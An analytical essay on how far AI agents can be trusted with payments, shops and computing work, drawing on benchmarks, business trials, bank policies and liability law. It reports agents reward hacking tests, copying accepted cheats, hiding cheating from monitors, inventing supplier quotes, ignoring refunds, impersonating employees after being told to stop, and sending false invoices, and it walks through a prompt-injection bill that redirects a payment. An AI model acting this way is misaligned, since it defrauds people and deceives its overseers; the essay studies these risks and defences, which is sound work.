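A firm can save most of the cost of checking if its agent flags the payments most likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, the agent flagged 5% of payments, which contained 60% of its errors. If lower confidence always means a higher chance of error, an agent needs a discrimination score of at least roughly 0.78 to match this. None of the 15 models averaged more than 0.75 across the two benchmarks, and the lowest average was 0.54.

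Calibration has improved a lot, especially in Claude models, but a well-calibrated agent's confidence ratings don't necessarily help its owner decide which answers to check. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it gives its right and wrong answers the same rating. On the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that most models' confidence ratings gave no information about which runs had succeeded. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to pick out their own failures.

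#### Broken rules

The most encouraging result is that newer agents break rules less often. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in about 50 of 78 airline runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in about five. But GPT-5.2, a few months older than GPT-5.5, did so in about four, so the recent trend looks flat, though the numbers are small.

Across the models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity. GPT-5.5's few violations were a little worse than that description suggests, averaging 0.6 on a scale where medium is 0.5 and high is 1.

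The agents broke a rule in about one run in 16, a much higher rate than one payment in 400. The comparison is rough, because handling an insistent airline customer is harder than paying a routine bill, and some violations, such as skipping an identity check on an honest caller, usually cost nothing. Still, the agents' most common mistake was getting the amount of money wrong.

### The objection that capability will fix it

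Rabanser and colleagues dispute the view that models will automatically become reliable as they improve. A model that never makes mistakes is consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence every time, but they argue that this holds only at perfect accuracy. Current models are far from that, and researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can still differ in the ways that matter to their owner.

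The point about harder benchmarks is the weaker half of that reply. Firms care how well an agent does a particular job, such as paying invoices, and that job doesn't get harder each year as benchmarks do. Better models could eventually make errors on it rare enough to ignore. The airline results are some evidence for this, since successes rose from about 16 of 78 runs to 62 in two years, but agents still failed about one run in five.

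The study may overstate agents' reliability in some ways and understate it in others. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of the work agents do, and the team used only one scaffold for each, so a better-built agent might have done better. Setting randomness to zero probably made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The AI judge also makes mistakes. The team did not test attacks such as prompt injection, or any models newer than May 2026, and several more capable models have come out since.

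In *New Paper*, a blog post on an earlier version of the work, the team tentatively suggests that its results help explain why agents had changed the economy only gradually while doing so well on tests.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how quickly AI agents are improving. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how they are calculated. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a person. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

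The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is much shorter, because an agent's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. For GPT-5 in 2025, the forum post *tdko's shortform* gives METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cut the task length by a factor of more than five.

The test can no longer reliably measure the most capable models. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, was about 12 hours at 50% success, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and warned that METR's estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. This is partly because few long tasks have known human completion times. Of the 228 tasks in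 the set METR adopted in January, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those (METR, 2026). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, also describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

#### What the horizons imply at 99%

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could make the result unreliable. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a reply to the excitement over Mythos, the critic Marcus objects that nobody therefore knows whether the trend continues at 95% or 99%. METR expects it does, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

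If GPT-5's curve keeps its shape at higher success rates, the model reaches 99% success only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. A newer model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% and a curve of the same shape would reach 80% on tasks of about three hours and 99% on tasks of about three and a half minutes. Entering and paying a bill takes a person roughly that long, but a 1% error rate is still four times what the firm with $2,000 payments can accept.

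The three-and-a-half-minute figure is very rough. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that, among tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, length hardly affects how difficult they are for AI. The agent's success rate would then be about the same throughout that range, so a small change in the data could move the 99% point from one end of it to the other. Fithian also concludes that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

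The estimated rate of improvement is more reliable than the estimated horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So it is reasonable to expect the 99% horizon to keep lengthening, but very hard to predict when it will be long enough for any particular job.

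An agent with an average success rate of 50% can also be reliable on many tasks. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An owner who could identify the tasks it always completes would have a very reliable agent for a limited set of jobs, which is how most firms already use agents.

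#### Tests and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and a program can score them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that, by METR's own account, very few of the tasks penalize mistakes. An agent can break its code on the third attempt, fix it on the fourth and still get full marks, but an agent that pays the wrong supplier and then the right one has lost the firm $8,400.

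Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers early evidence from real workplaces, using figures OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam concludes that the gap between forecasts and reality is widening. The data cover two companies over a few months, and Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had released less.

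### Failures that are not random

Some failures are systematic, but the measurements so far are average rates, as if failures were random. In reward hacking, for example, errors concentrate where the checks are weakest.

When the Princeton team audited its own GAIA setup, it found that agents could open a file containing the answers, and that in many cases an agent had gone straight to a website that hosts them. Without the audit, the team would have recorded those runs as successes. It removed the answers and blocked the sites before publishing its final results.

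#### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how this behaviour passes between them. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish the task honestly. Agents that cheated typically wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

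Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each member's code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Very small cues affected how often agents cheated. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases (44%), while team agents with an empty file but without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68 (6%).

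Catching a cheat often did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer that read the code let through only one cheat in 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the file copied it. In nearly all of those 59 cases, the cheat was labelled as rejected by the reviewer. When the file listed a cheat as accepted, adding a note that an audit had reversed the decision cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they arrived early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the file gave no verdict on the cheat, and 82% did when it listed the cheat as accepted.

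The habit partly carried over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time when they then got a new problem with an empty file, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' code, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

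One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This doesn't show that Anthropic has solved the problem, since Vaid tested only one of its models and cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid's evidence also comes entirely from programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments the first cheat was planted. Nobody knows how often such a cheat would appear in a real firm.

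#### Why an average error rate misses this

Suppose a firm tests agents running the OpenAI model one at a time and finds that 7% cheat. It would expect about one agent to cheat on a team of 16. But if the team's shared file already contains an accepted cheat, the firm should expect about 15 to cheat. The model and the rule are the same in both cases, so the 7% rate is specific to the test conditions.

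The break-even formula for checking fails here too. A firm might measure the share of errors its reviewer catches by slipping ordinary mistakes into the work. But a reward hack is whatever gets past the check, so the share of hacks the check catches is close to zero. For example, a payment agent scored on matching invoices to purchase orders could raise its score by editing the purchase orders, and the firm's matching program would then find no mismatches.

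Monitoring models for cheating can make it harder to detect if developers use the results in training. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor checked models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers added the monitor's judgement to the training reward, models under strong optimisation kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning.

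The most worrying case is misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. These errors may be most common where the stakes are highest. Suppose a firm makes 100,000 payments a year, 100 of them for $2 million and the rest for $2,000. One agent misdirects one payment in every 1,000 at random. Nearly all of these are small, and the firm loses about $400,000 a year on average. A second agent has the same error rate, but the 100 payments it misdirects are the large ones, so the firm loses $200 million. In a trial of 1,200 small payments, the first agent would probably make at least one mistake, while the second would make none.

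Like the second agent, embezzlers and attackers who use prompt injection choose where to strike. Nobody has shown that today's commercial agents would steal from a payroll, but agents have gone well outside their instructions to get a better score. The most serious case was in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

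## Agents that handle money

Since early 2025, a few companies have given AI agents real money and published the results. The sums were mostly small and the backers could afford to lose them, so these trials don't show how often an agent would misdirect a $2 million transfer. They are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes agents make when they can spend money, and of how much control their owners actually gave them.

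### Project Vend

The best-known trial is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first month, in spring 2025. The agent, called Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its emails reached only Andon Labs, which secretly posed as the wholesaler and charged by the hour to restock the fridge.

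The shop lost money, partly because Claudius didn't check its facts. Staff had started ordering tungsten cubes as a joke, and Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. Its steepest loss came from buying a batch of metal cubes and then offering them for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also passed up easy profits. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind.

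Claudius also lost money by giving in to customers' requests. Employees persuaded it to offer discount codes, then to apply them to prices it had already quoted, and it gave away a tungsten cube. When one employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree.

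The second phase went much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an update published that December, reports that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared and that Claudius had machines in New York and London. But Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed many things at once, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from any one change. They replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They gave Claudius software for tracking customers, a record of what each item had cost, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links to collect money before ordering. They also told it to check costs and delivery times before quoting. The staff were also growing tired of haggling. Anthropic counts the checking procedure among the most effective changes, which makes sense because it directly prevents sales below cost.

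The companies added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose some discipline, but this may have made things worse. Although discounts fell by about 80%, Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and so had many of the same blind spots.

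Claudius also remained easy to fool. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic also lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent there started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

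In Project Vend, often described as an AI running a business, Claudius never controlled spending on its own. It could set prices and promise discounts alone, but even in the second phase Anthropic gave it no way to pay for purchases, so a person had to approve each one first.

### A simulated year of business

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, where every model faces the same conditions. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, and it excludes the cost of running the model.

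By late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench 2 with an average of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times the top score. The top score had been rising by about $822 a month. At that rate, agents would need almost five more years to match the human figure, though progress may not be linear.

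The high scores also include money that a real business could not keep. In Andon's competitive version of the test, several agents operate machines at the same location. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented rival quotes when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 price truces with other agents. It recognised that price-fixing could violate US antitrust law, but later moved towards a similar scheme. Over six runs it refunded customers only $8.54 in total, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still finished ahead of it. Opus 5 had worked out that it could keep more money by leaving refund requests unanswered, since nothing clearly punished it for doing so. This is close to reward hacking, since the test scored only the bank balance. A real shop that ignored refund requests would soon face disputed card payments and perhaps a lawsuit.

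### Shops, cafés and start-ups

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna had a $100,000 budget, a company credit card, internet access, and instructions to open a store and turn a profit. Luna chose the goods, set the prices and interviewed job applicants. Bloomberg covered its stock choices in *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

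After about five months, a little over $60,000 of the budget remained, according to the German trade site etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Sales came to about $20,000, and the AI model alone cost about as much. Luna made some obvious mistakes, such as charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. But Andon had signed a lease at $7,500 a month, and five months' rent was $37,500, nearly twice the shop's sales. A good human manager might also have lost money there, and without a similar human-run shop for comparison, nobody can say how much of the loss was Luna's fault.

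Luna also had more supervision than "AI-run store" suggests. A separate system continuously compares its behaviour with its instructions and alerts Andon's staff, who can step in. etailment reports that they have done so several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law. Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after Andon prompted it to look up an attendance policy it had written and lost track of. Andon's staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna needed a person's approval to dismiss someone, although it could spend money without asking.

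Andon's café in Stockholm, which opened the same month under an agent called Mona, started with about $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000. Mona had bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon said the agent forgot old orders once they no longer fit in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* adds that much of the money went on one-off set-up costs, so the early figures made the café look worse than it was.

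Set-up costs can't explain the café's results in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that by then the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), from the Vietnamese site Kenh14, describes one likely reason. Mona had noticed in the summer that some pastries went unsold, so it stopped ordering fresh food altogether. This reduced waste, the measure Mona was watching, but customers who came in at lunchtime found nothing to eat except wrapped chocolate balls and left.

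According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona also emailed the alcohol licensing department under an Andon employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. After Andon told it to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name.

Lukas Petersson, Andon's co-founder, is much more optimistic about vending machines. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he says humans probably couldn't run the office machine much better, and guesses that AI could run something like Walmart in two years. Petersson has a company to promote, and his first claim is hard to reconcile with Andon's own estimate that a strong human strategy would earn four times what the best model does. The office machine is an easier test, though, with friendly customers and people on hand to help. He also says that agents do worse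 as an operation gets more complicated. In one demonstration, an agent handling dozens of requests lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before the deadline.

#### Agents that choose their own business

Two shorter trials let agents decide how to make money. In September 2026, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven agents $300 each, a computer, and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing. Most slept for the majority of the time, one for more than 40 hours straight. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a discussion forum and spammed them. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too much, it switched to sending invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs immediately voided the invoices.

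The agents spent about $360 of their combined $2,100, so the spending cap worked. But a spending cap limits only the owner's losses, and Qwen's invoices put other people's money at risk. A firm that lets an agent send bills needs a separate limit on billing. The trial's largest cost was the models, at about $2,800.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on December 5, 2026, gave current models more money and stricter rules. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, a US bank account and a debit card. They had no human help, and the rules banned unsolicited messages to strangers.

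| Model's maker | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | $89 | $254 |
| Anthropic | 11 | $203 | $503 |
| Google | 1 | $256 | $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, for a total of $2,742, or about 18% of the capital. OpenAI's model ranked first without selling anything because it spent the least. A new business rarely covers its advertising in 77 hours, so the ranking mostly reflects caution, and a longer trial could easily reverse it.

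#### Trading

Financial trading gives faster feedback, because an agent can open and close a position within minutes. In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in a contest called Alpha Arena. When the first season ended about two weeks later, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four had lost between roughly 30% and 63%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came last. Together the six lost about 28% of their money. The results can't separate skill from luck, because the contest was short, each model had only one account, and borrowed money magnified every gain and loss.

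### A bill that gives orders

Agents still make mistakes when paying bills, which is easier than inventing a business. In the Princeton team's airline tests, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund. ShellBench, a benchmark released in November 2026, tests agents on personal errands in an environment with email, calendars, bills, out-of-date information and phishing attempts. In one of its tasks, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time, according to UA.News' *Agenci AI nie wykonali ponad jednej trzeciej codziennych zadań*, a Polish summary of TechCrunch's report. The researchers built such tasks to be tricky, so the figure isn't an error rate for ordinary bills.

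An agent that pays bills may have to deal with bills written to deceive it, as well as a confusing mix of old and new ones. One way to deceive it is prompt injection, which works because a language model receives its owner's instructions, web pages and strangers' emails as text in the same stream. The model has no guaranteed way to tell an order from its owner from an order inside a document.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay this month's plumbing bill. A criminal has broken into the plumber's email and added a line to the bill in tiny, pale type, telling AI assistants that the plumber has changed banks, giving a new account number, and asking them not to bother the customer about it. A person would probably never notice the line, but the agent reads it as easily as the amount due. If the agent obeys, it logs in with the right password, pays the right amount on the expected date, and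 reports that it has paid the plumber. Neither the bank nor the customer has an obvious reason for suspicion until the plumber asks for the money.

Developers can train models to ignore such text, and models resist some deception. In Petersson's demonstration, the agent rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior staff. But an attacker can keep trying new wordings and needs only one to work. A safer defense is ordinary software that blocks payments to anyone not on an approved list, which the agent can't edit. The criminal's account isn't on the list, so the software holds the payment until the customer has phoned the plumber.

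The list still requires a person to approve every new payee, and it can't stop an agent from leaking information. In 18.6% of attempts at another ShellBench task, agents failed to recognise and hide a confidential token for transferring bank data. A thief who obtains a working token may be able to use it without the agent.

### The banks' response

In October 2026, Axios reported that major US banks were finding unvetted AI agents inside customer accounts (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). Usually the customer had given the agent a username and password, which breaks most banks' rule that people must log in themselves. In other cases, agents had contacted call centres or taken actions that appeared to go beyond the customer's instructions. Many banks could not tell whether the customer had directed an agent's activity.

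Mills's sources said that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were also restricting them. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had already told investors that admitting just any outside agent was too risky for customers and the bank. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports that Citi lets customers share limited information through approved providers but doesn't let agents log in or make transactions. Charles Schwab, a large broker, also blocks unauthorised agents, including Meta's assistant Muse. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, put attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. That is very few for a firm with tens of millions of accounts, though it includes only the agents that Schwab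 detected.

There is little evidence that anyone was harmed. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. Mills told CBS News (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*) that the agents were not hacking or emptying accounts and were mostly following their users' instructions. In one example, an agent phoned a bank to complain without any customer's approval.

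David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, objected to the alarm, arguing that an agent's login with a password its customer gave it may break the bank's terms but is very different from a cyberattack. He said banks should support such agents, and that those wanting to limit them could start with read-only access, which would let an agent point out that a customer spends too much on restaurants but not pay for anything. Sacks agreed that permission to move money "is a different risk category" and needs care. Mills reported that most banks have allowed read-only access or are moving that way, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to.

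Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* notes that an agent could automatically move a customer's idle cash to whichever account pays the most interest, and banks depend on cheap deposits. The episode therefore only partly supports the premise that owners will withhold control. The banks refused, but the customers, who own the money, had already handed over their passwords, more for convenience than because the agents had proved reliable.

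### Who pays for an agent's mistake

How cautious a bank is about AI agents depends partly on who would bear the loss from an agent's mistake. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that responsibility for an agent's unintended payment is unresolved and that Bank of America is working on rules for it. Existing US law settles part of who is responsible.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 protects consumers from unauthorised electronic payments. A customer who reports a stolen card or code within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for a later report, and a customer who doesn't report a fraudulent payment within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it can lose more. But a payment doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the card, code or other means of access, unless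 the customer had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, which implements the Act, a customer who lends a bank card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if the borrower takes more than agreed.

An AI agent with the customer's password looks a lot like that co-worker. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so a court might treat the agent's payment as made by the customer or by the company that runs the agent. Either way, the customer would probably struggle to recover the money from the bank. If the agent pays $840 on an $84 bill, the customer would have to ask the payee for a refund or make a claim against the agent's provider, whose terms of service may rule out such a claim.

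Prompt injection makes this harder, since the customer's case depends on what the agent was tricked into doing, even when the loss is the same. If the doctored plumbing bill tricks the agent into revealing the password and the thief logs in, the customer has a good case, because the commentary treats a payment as unauthorised when a thief got the means of access by fraud. The customer's case is much weaker if the bill tricks the agent into making the payment itself.

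Even if customers bear most of these losses, banks are still at risk, because when a customer disputes a payment, the Act requires the bank to prove that the customer authorised it. A bank that can't tell an agent from its owner, or a permitted agent from a thief using a stolen password, will sometimes be unable to prove this. Banks therefore have a good reason to want agents to identify themselves. Business Today reports that Wells Fargo and JPMorgan are rewriting their terms to clarify liability. Under the Act, however, a contract can't remove the protections that the Act gives consumers.

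Those protections cover only personal accounts. A company such as the parts manufacturer relies mainly on state commercial law, under which it generally bears the loss from a fraudulent transfer if the bank acted in good faith and followed a reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. A firm that gives an agent the credentials for that procedure should assume its own money is at risk.

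### Limits on what an agent can do

Firms are building systems that give agents limited authority, rather than blocking them or trusting them completely. Schwab plans to let outside agents fetch balances and do research through the Model Context Protocol, but not move money. Anthropic and OpenAI have also offered finance tools that can read a customer's accounts but cannot make payments. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to approve any transfer before money leaves an account.

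Card networks go further and let agents spend. In April 2025, Visa announced a system that gives an agent a digital token instead of the card number and lets the cardholder set spending limits and conditions. Robinhood, an online broker, restricts agents to accounts separate from the customer's main one. If a customer puts $500 into such an account and the agent cannot borrow, the agent can lose at most $500, even if it falls for every scam. The customer can then decide whether the convenience is worth the risk without knowing the agent's error rate.

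Attackers also look for whatever the limits don't cover. Criminals might, for example, make many small charges, so a cap on each purchase needs a cap on the total as well. A customer who finds the limit annoying can raise it, unless the bank or broker sets a maximum.

### Software that already trades without asking

Software has spent money unsupervised in financial markets for decades. It places huge numbers of orders every day, far too quickly for a person to approve each one. Regulators and exchanges have allowed this under limits, many of which they added or tightened after something went wrong.

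The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 shows what can happen when a trading program has no limit on price or time. According to a joint report published that September by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a large trader used a program on an already volatile day to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set only to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

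Share indices fell by a further 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their values moments earlier. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted the fall in the futures contract by pausing trading for five seconds. Buyers then returned and the price began to recover.

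Exchanges soon began pausing trading in a large company's shares when the price moved 10% within five minutes, and later replaced those pauses with price bands outside which trades can't take place. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has been enough to pause the whole market, whereas the old rule required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. In November 2010 the SEC also adopted its market access rule, which requires brokers to have automatic checks that block orders above preset financial limits before they reach an exchange.

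Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, was subject to that rule when its software failed on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. Customer orders sent to the eighth server accidentally activated a disused function, which kept sending trades to the market without registering that those orders had already been filled. While handling 212 small customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

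Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails mentioning the error, but they were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which spread the fault to those servers too. Knight had financial limits for its accounts, but they were not connected to the part of the system that sent orders, so they could not block any. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the market access rule.

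After these failures, regulators still did not require a person to approve each trade. That is good evidence that people will let software act alone with large sums, but the software had narrow tasks and hard limits, and the limits improved only after expensive accidents. Knight's case also shows the weakness of after-the-fact review, since a fault can ruin a firm within hours, before anyone checks the agent's payments.

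The comparison with AI agents has two weaknesses. Exchanges can cancel some bad trades, as they did with the most extreme ones from the Flash Crash, but a firm may be unable to recover a bank transfer sent to a thief. Trading programs also follow rules that engineers wrote and respond mostly to prices and orders. Knight's engineers could trace the loss to particular lines of code. An agent that reads emails and invoices can follow instructions from anyone who writes to it, and its developers can't yet trace its behavior through the language model in the same way.

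## Agents that run software and computing infrastructure

An AI company that wants an agent to run experiments can give it an account on the company's own computers, whereas a manufacturer that wants an agent to pay its bills has to deal with a bank, which may refuse to let the agent log in. The AI company doesn't need a regulator's permission, and even if it rents its chips from a cloud provider, nobody outside the company approves the individual commands. The company also usually bears the consequences of the agent's mistakes, so it can decide how many to accept.

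Many of those mistakes are cheap. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI models choose experiments, uses prices of $2.50 for an hour on an H100, a common AI chip, and $119 for an hour of an expert researcher's time. At those prices, an experiment that wastes 40 chip-hours costs $100, and a ten-minute check by the researcher costs about $20. If the check catches four in five bad experiments, it pays for itself only when more than one experiment in four is a waste. A training run that occupies 20,000 chips for 60 days costs $72 million. If a week of the researcher's time spent checking the plan also catches four in five fatal flaws, it is worth the cost when more than about one such plan in 12,000 has one. A company could sensibly let an agent run thousands of small experiments and still want people to approve the large training run.

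Engineers can also undo many computing mistakes by going back to an earlier version of a program, restarting a server or repeating an experiment. But they can't take back a leaked password, or recover data that has no surviving copy or the chip time that a failed training run used.

### Cooling Google's data centres

In an early success, DeepMind, Google's AI lab, built a system to cool the company's data centres. At first the system only made recommendations, which staff could accept or reject. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), this cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%. In August 2018, DeepMind announced that the system now controlled the cooling directly at several sites.

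*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controls data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use, and the system picks the combination predicted to use the least energy within safety limits set by the operators. It sends those settings to the data centre, where a separate local control system checks them against its own limits before applying them.

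Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, including this double check. The system discards low-confidence actions. If the system breaks a safety limit, the controls switch automatically and smoothly to a neutral state to avoid sudden changes to the equipment. Operators can override any action or leave AI control at any time, and the ordinary rule-based controls then take over.

DeepMind reported that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months. That is less than the recommendation system had saved, though the two figures may not be comparable. Gamble and Gao explain that they kept the system within a narrower range of settings, giving up some savings for safety.

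DeepMind gave the system direct control partly because operators said that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand. At one decision every five minutes, a site needs 288 decisions a day. The request came from the people who approved the recommendations, which is evidence against the premise that owners will hold on to control.

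It was a very favourable case, though, because the system could adjust only cooling equipment and a program can easily check whether a temperature is above its limit. A language-model agent with an account on a server can do almost anything a person with that account can do, and nobody can write down a safe range for all of those actions.

### Two deleted databases

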